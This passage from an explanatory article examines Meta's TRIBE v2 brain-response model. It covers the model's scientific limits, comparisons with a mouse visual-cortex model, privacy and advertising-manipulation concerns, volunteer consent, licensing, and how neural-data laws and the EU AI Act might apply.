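The model's structure limits the experiments. Researchers can change the film or remove an input, but they cannot usefully change the simulated brain. TRIBE v2 computes the activity at every point from the same set of signals, and no point affects any other. Setting the predicted activity in the face area to zero would leave the rest of the map unchanged. In a person, damage to the face area would also affect the areas that receive signals from it.

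A newer model of the visual system allows this kind of experiment. Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, describes changing the predicted activity in one brain region and simulating how the other regions respond to the same image. The simulated responses reproduced the correlations between regions in real scans better than a linear model did.

Those correlations do not establish cause and effect. Suppose attention makes regions A and B more active at the same time, although neither sends signals to the other. Noema might predict that reducing activity in A would reduce it in B, but a real experiment would show no change in B. Adeli therefore suggests using the model to screen hypotheses, which researchers would still have to test in brains.

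### What Meta's researchers concede

d'Ascoli and colleagues list several limitations. They describe the model's treatment of the brain as a passive observer as a more fundamental limitation than the coarse signal or the missing senses. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrations:

| Limitation | What the model therefore can't explain |
|---|---|
| fMRI is too slow to follow the firing of neurons | The order in which brain areas exchange signals as someone recognises a word |
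| The inputs cover only sight, sound and language | How people keep their balance or recognise a smell |
| The model treats the brain as a passive observer and produces no behaviour | How someone decides what to say or reaches for a cup |
| It represents a static adult brain, without illness or development | How children learn to read, or how language recovers after a stroke |

More scans of people watching films would not remove any of these limitations. Modelling behaviour would require recordings of people doing things, and more hours of scanning would not make the signal faster. D'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out behaviour, which brings them closer to Brunton than the debate might suggest. However, they see this as a gap to fill later, while Brunton thinks that understanding the brain requires taking the body into account.

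### What the mouse model adds

Wang and colleagues could check their mouse model in ways that are not available for TRIBE v2. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice and trained the shared part of the model on eight of the mice. For a new mouse, they kept that part fixed and trained only the parts specific to that animal. With less than 30 minutes of recordings, the model reached a normalised correlation of 0.65. Models trained on one mouse alone needed more than an hour of recordings to reach the same score.

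They then repeated classic experiments on both the mice and the model. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle. For the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest preference, the model's estimate typically differed from the measured angle by only 4 degrees. The model had learned only from natural videos, not from the patterns used in this test. It also recovered the map of the visual field, which is missing from TRIBE v2.

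The most unusual test concerned anatomy. Researchers had recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse and then imaged the same cubic millimetre of tissue with an electron microscope. In the model, each of these neurons has 512 weights that describe what it responds to. Wang and colleagues tried to work out a neuron's anatomy from those weights alone:

| Property | Accuracy from the weights | Chance |
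|---|---|---|
| Which of four visual areas the neuron is in | 68% | 25% |
| Which of 11 cell types it belongs to | 32% | 9% |

The model's training data included no information about cell types. Depth could have explained part of the second result, because different cell types lie at different depths and deeper recordings are noisier. But the weights still improved the classification when Wang and colleagues accounted for depth. In a companion study, the weights also helped predict which neurons connect to each other, beyond what the distance between the neurons could explain.

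The mouse result is stronger evidence than the networks in TRIBE v2's output layer, because the mouse researchers checked their model against a different kind of data. Meta's researchers compared maps learned from brain activity with other maps of brain activity. Researchers can't run the mouse test on TRIBE v2, since each point it predicts combines the activity of a huge number of neurons. A rough equivalent would be to test whether its output weights predict differences in cell structure between cortical areas, as measured in tissue from donated brains.

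Serre and Pavlick still think the anatomical matches fall well short of a mechanism. They are right that identifying a cell's type doesn't reveal what that type contributes to vision. But it gives researchers a place to look for a mechanism, which supports Mineault's claim that prediction can lead to mechanisms. Like TRIBE v2, the mouse model covers only passive viewing, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

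### Which disagreements could experiments settle?

Researchers can use harder tests to distinguish models that predict equally well. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes models that seemed equally good until researchers used them to generate images meant to control the firing of monkeys' neurons precisely. The Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), an interview with the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, discusses the related strategy of provoking disagreement between models. If two models both score 0.4 on ordinary films, scanning people while they watch more films may not distinguish them. A single experiment could, if it used a clip for which one model predicts a strong response and the other predicts none.

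Several of the disputes above are open to tests of this kind, but others depend on what people want from an explanation:

| Question | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does modelling the body improve predictions in new situations? | Yes, by comparing models with and without a body on recordings of freely moving animals |
| Will more data close the gap between models and brains? | Yes, if researchers measure the gap against a noise ceiling |
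| Do differences between laboratories hold the models back? | Yes, by training on standardised and unstandardised versions of the same amount of data |
| Can a model predict what happens when part of the brain is damaged or stimulated? | Yes, by making the prediction before the experiment |
| Is an accurate model that nobody can understand an explanation? | No |
| Does one network for many tasks count as a unified theory? | No |

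In *Why We Systems Neuroscientists Should (Usually) Be Quietists*, Kording (2026) recommends quietism, philosophers' term for declining to take up certain philosophical disputes. That seems sensible for the last two rows, because the answer depends on the purpose. Serre and Pavlick themselves name uses for which accurate prediction is critical, such as adjusting deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease from moment to moment. A doctor could use a reliable model for this without understanding how the model works, but a researcher who wants to know why the disease disrupts movement would need to find the mechanism.

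## Does it threaten privacy or make manipulation easier?

TRIBE v2 poses little threat to privacy, because it predicts an average response and needs no data about the viewer. Manipulation is the more realistic worry, since anyone can use the model to score advertisements or videos without a brain scanner. But there is no good evidence that such scores help anyone manipulate viewers, and large platforms can already measure what people click on and how long they watch. Most rules about brain data don't seem to cover predicted responses.

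### Who raised concerns?

The early coverage mostly ignored both issues. heise online didn't mention privacy, and King talked to IBM Think about medicine, not advertising.

The most detailed criticism came in May from Naveen A, the columnist who also questioned whether the model explains anything. Naveen A considers secret scanning physically implausible because an fMRI scanner costs millions of dollars, but worries that the same technical progress will speed up decoding with more portable equipment, such as EEG caps, where consent is harder to guarantee and companies already sell products whose legal status is unclear. Naveen A also argues that publishing the weights changes the question from who controls the model to who is responsible for what others build with it.

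Marketing writers saw the model's commercial potential within days. In *When an AI "reads the brain" before the market understands*, Wolfenstein (2026) wrote that TRIBE v2 is not a mind reader but pointed out that Meta's main business is advertising. The Keyword, a trade site, suggested that companies could use the model to evaluate advertisements before any audience sees them.

In the ethics statement of *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, Barada Sahu and Shivesh Pandey warn that others could use models like TRIBE to make manipulative media designed to hold people's attention. They found no link between the model's predictions and the moments people replay on YouTube.

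### Why do people confuse it with a mind reader?

Three months after TRIBE v2, Meta announced Brain2Qwerty v2, a model that does turn brain activity into text. Nine volunteers each spent ten hours in a magnetoencephalography (MEG) scanner, a helmet-like machine that records the weak magnetic fields the brain produces. During the scans they typed about 22,000 sentences, which the model learned to reconstruct from the recordings.

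*Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026) gives an average word error rate of 39 per cent. The usual formula is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the true sentence

If the model gets three words of a ten-word sentence wrong and leaves one out, the error rate is 40 per cent. Meta reports the same result as a word accuracy of 61 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for other methods that don't require surgery. For the best volunteer, accuracy was 78 per cent, and more than half of the sentences had at most one wrong word.

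| | TRIBE v2 | Brain2Qwerty v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Video, sound or text | Brain recordings of someone typing |
| Output | The predicted brain response of an average person | The sentence the person typed |
| Volunteers in the training data | 25 | 9 |
| Scanner needed to use it | None | MEG |

TRIBE v2 and Brain2Qwerty are easy to confuse because both come from Meta. The company's announcement of Brain2Qwerty v2 also presents TRIBE v2 as part of the same effort to build models of the brain. Headlines about "reading the brain" add to the confusion.

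Brain2Qwerty v2 is closer to mind reading than TRIBE v2, but it is a poor tool for spying. The person has to type while sitting in a large scanner, and anyone who could arrange that could read the text on the screen. The Next Web (2026) points out that the system's need to learn from typing is also a problem for its intended users, who can't type.

### Could an encoding model help to decode thoughts?

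It could, as one part of a decoder. By Bayes' rule,

P(stimulus | scan) ∝ P(scan | stimulus) × P(stimulus)

An encoding model helps estimate the first term on the right, which is how well a scan fits a particular stimulus. A program can propose many sentences, predict the brain response to each, and keep the sentence whose prediction best matches the real scan. Jerry Tang and colleagues built a decoder of this type in 2023, which d'Ascoli and colleagues cite as an example of work different in kind from TRIBE v2. The decoder recovered the gist of stories that people heard in an fMRI scanner. But it worked badly when the encoding model was built from other people's brain data, and volunteers could defeat it by thinking about something else.

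TRIBE v2's predictions have already reduced the scanning that Meta's image decoders need, which gives some support to Naveen A's worry. But those decoders still needed hours of scans from a cooperative volunteer, and nobody appears to have shown a similar reduction with portable devices.

Adapting TRIBE v2 to a particular person requires brain scans of that person, so people who have never been scanned have little reason to fear that someone will build a version of the model adapted to them. A hospital or laboratory that holds people's scans could build personal versions without asking them, which is a reason to control access to the scans.

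### What did the volunteers agree to?

All the volunteers took part in studies run by other groups, and the TRIBE v2 paper has no section on ethics or consent. Those groups had described all eight datasets by 2024, before the first TRIBE model appeared, so the volunteers can't have agreed specifically to a model that strangers would use to score headlines.

Participants may have agreed to broader use of their recordings, since consent forms for public datasets usually let other researchers reuse anonymised data for purposes not yet foreseen. Whether that includes research by an advertising company, or a commercial product, depends on the wording of each form and each group's data-sharing terms.

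Meta's release gives the volunteers some protection by leaving out their individual output layers. However, if a volunteer later withdrew, the original research group could delete their scans from its server, but it could not remove the scans' influence from copies of TRIBE v2 that people had already downloaded.

### What have people built with it?

Outside developers soon began making tools for scoring content. Four days after the release, Yesilyurt (2026), in *How I Turned Meta AI's Brain Scanner Model Into a Free SEO Tool*, presented NeuralSEO, a tool for search engine optimisation (SEO), the work of attracting more visitors from search engines. It runs a text through TRIBE v2, then scores the text for qualities such as "Hook Strength" and ranks titles by predicted clicks.

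The method is a poor match for how people search. TRIBE v2 works from a spoken version of the text, and a ten-word title takes about four seconds to say, so the model makes only about four predictions for it. A person looking at search results reads silently, compares several titles and usually wants something in particular, none of which is included in the model's input.

Other tools are aimed more at researchers. AlphaNeural lists CortexLab, a toolkit with a "Cognitive Load Scorer" for estimating how mentally demanding a video or recording is. NeuralPrint's *Documentation* describes a non-commercial tool that shows predicted brain activity for material users supply. It claims reliable predictions for "any everyday video, audio, or text", which goes well beyond the evidence. However, the same page recommends using the model only for passive perception and advises against medical claims.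 The "virality score" on Replicate is another example.

A developer could go further and change the content to raise its score. The simplest way is to have an AI model write 100 versions of an advertisement, score each with TRIBE v2, keep the best few, and ask for variations on those. After many rounds, the advertisement would have a very high predicted response. But it might not affect people strongly, because the search can select versions that TRIBE v2 wrongly scores too high, as probably happened with the images optimised for the face area.

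### Does the licence prevent commercial use?

TRIBE v2 has a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC) that prohibits most commercial use by outsiders but doesn't restrict Meta. Users may copy and adapt the model if they credit its source and if their use is not "primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation".

Whether the licence allows a use depends on its purpose. A student can run NeuralSEO out of curiosity, but a shop that runs it to attract customers is probably breaking the licence, even though the tool is free. Such use would be hard to detect, because an advertisement doesn't show how its makers chose it. The licence also covers only Meta's code and weights, so a company could train a similar model from scratch if it had suitable brain recordings and permission to use them commercially.

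Meta grants the licence as the owner of TRIBE v2, so it doesn't need permission to use the model. It could use TRIBE v2 in its own products or sell a commercial licence to someone else, as long as the terms of the eight datasets and the volunteers' consent allow it. The choice of licence is also weak evidence of Meta's intentions, because FAIR customarily releases its work this way, according to heise online.

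The Hugging Face page for Meta's *tribev2* mislabelled the licence as CC BY, which allows commercial use, until an editor corrected it on 27 March. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so someone who downloaded the model before then could try to claim commercial rights. The claim looks weak, because Meta had named the non-commercial licence in its announcement.

In that announcement, Meta named neuroscience, the treatment of neurological disorders and better AI systems as uses for the model, but did not mention advertisements or feeds. According to The Keyword, Meta has not announced plans to put TRIBE v2 into its advertising products, but that doesn't rule out its doing so later.

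### Is a predicted brain response more useful than counting clicks?

For a large platform, probably not. It wants to know what people will do, and it can measure that directly.

Suppose a company has 100 versions of an advertisement. Their true click rates average 5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If the company picks the version with the highest score, the expected gain is roughly

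gain = 2.5 × *r* × 0.5 percentage points

where *r* is the correlation between the score and the true click rate. The 2.5 is there because the best of 100 versions typically lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

No study has measured *r* for TRIBE v2 and clicks. A generous guess is 0.14, the largest correlation consistent with the study of YouTube replays. That would raise the click rate by about 0.18 percentage points, from 5 to 5.18 per cent. If the company instead shows each version to 10,000 people and counts the clicks, the measured rates correlate with the true ones at about 0.92, and the gain is 1.15 points. If *r* is 0.14, the score from TRIBE v2 would be as informative as showing each version to 38 people.

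Sahu and Pandey also tested whether the model's predicted responses were related to popularity among their 48 videos. The average strength of the predicted response had a correlation of −0.09 with views and −0.14 with likes, neither distinguishable from zero. Like the replay test, this one included only popular videos.

Clicks and viewing time differ from person to person, so a platform can use them to learn what keeps a particular user watching. The released TRIBE v2 predicts the same brain response to a video for everyone, so existing recommendation systems are better suited to finding and exploiting an individual's weaknesses.

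Computing time is another obstacle, though not a decisive one. Sahu and Pandey analysed one minute of each clip, which took 6 to 13 minutes of graphics-processor time. At that rate, scoring a million such clips a day would occupy roughly 4,000 to 9,000 processors around the clock. A company of Meta's size could afford this, and its engineers could probably make the process faster, but the expense would be worthwhile only if the scores added something to the behavioural data the company already collects.

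The model would be more attractive where behavioural data don't exist. A small advertiser may not have 3,800 people to test 100 versions on, and a political campaign may not want to show its rejected messages to anyone. AI models can also write far more versions than a company could test on people, so even a weak score might be useful as a first filter. But TRIBE v2 would compete in all these cases with simpler tools, such as a model trained on clicks from past advertisements, and nobody has shown that it outperforms them.

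### Do current laws cover predicted responses?

Laws on brain data mostly protect measurements taken from a person. TRIBE v2 instead computes its predictions from a film, and they don't describe any particular person.

*The Human Brain* (Mathews and Nadel, 2025), a training session for lawyers, covered American laws on neural data. Nadel works for Meta's Reality Labs, which makes headsets and smart glasses. By October 2025, four states regulated neural data. *Mind Your Mind* (EBRAINS, 2026) names California, Colorado and Montana, and the fourth is Connecticut.

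Colorado's law, passed in 2024, defines neural data as information generated by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. The law applies only if a company uses the data, or intends to use them, to identify people, so it may exclude even some real brain scans. California's law, passed the same year, has a similar definition but explicitly excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, which seems to include a brain response predicted from a video.

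A version of TRIBE v2 adapted to one person would be harder to classify. The scans used to adapt it would be neural data under California law. Its predictions would come partly from those scans and partly from a video, and it's unclear whether they would meet the definition of neural data. They might still count as ordinary personal information, since California's general privacy law covers inferences that a company draws about someone to build a profile.

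UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. According to EBRAINS, it also covers "indirect neural data", such as eye movements, heart rate and facial expressions, when someone uses them to infer a person's mental state. Magee, Ienca and Farahany (2024), in *Beyond neural data*, discuss a similar category, which they call cognitive biometrics. Farahany now chairs a committee studying how American states should regulate mental privacy, according to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*.

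These broader categories still require data measured from a person. They would apply if a company combined TRIBE v2's predictions with a viewer's eye movements from a headset, but not if it only ran an advertisement through the model.

The European Union's AI Act takes another approach. Its ban on manipulation, which took effect in February 2025, depends on what an AI system does to people, so it makes no difference whether a company used brain data. But several conditions must hold together:

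- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A shampoo advertisement would not meet these conditions just because its makers had used TRIBE v2 to choose it. According to the Act's preamble, common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A gambling company might well break the law if it used the model to design deceptive messages that led people to lose their savings, but the same messages would probably be illegal if the company had designed them without TRIBE v2.

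Elizalde Carranza's *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* examines how four of the Act's prohibitions might apply to devices that record or stimulate the brain. TRIBE v2 is not such a device. The Act's rules on emotion recognition don't seem to apply to it either, because they concern systems that use people's biometric data.

| Rule | Does it cover scans of a particular person? | Does it cover an average response predicted from a video? |
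|---|---|---|
| State neural-data laws | Often, depending on the state and the use | Probably not |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Yes, but it is not binding | Probably not |
| The AI Act's ban on manipulation | Only if someone uses them in a banned practice | Only if someone uses it in a banned practice |

The Centre for Future Generations argues that terms such as "neurorights" and "cognitive liberty" refer to different protections, with gaps between them. Predicted brain responses fall into one of those gaps, but this matters only if using them influences people more than existing methods do.

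Naveen A proposes three new rules: companies should disclose the training data behind any brain model they use commercially or in medicine, regulators should audit fine-tuning on identifiable people's brain data, and the law should separate research on encoding from the use of decoders. The first two would help protect volunteers and patients. The third would be difficult to apply, because an encoding model can be part of a decoder. None would stop a company from scoring advertisements with a model of the average brain. A rule against that kind of manipulation would have to be based on the effect on the audience, as in the AI Act.
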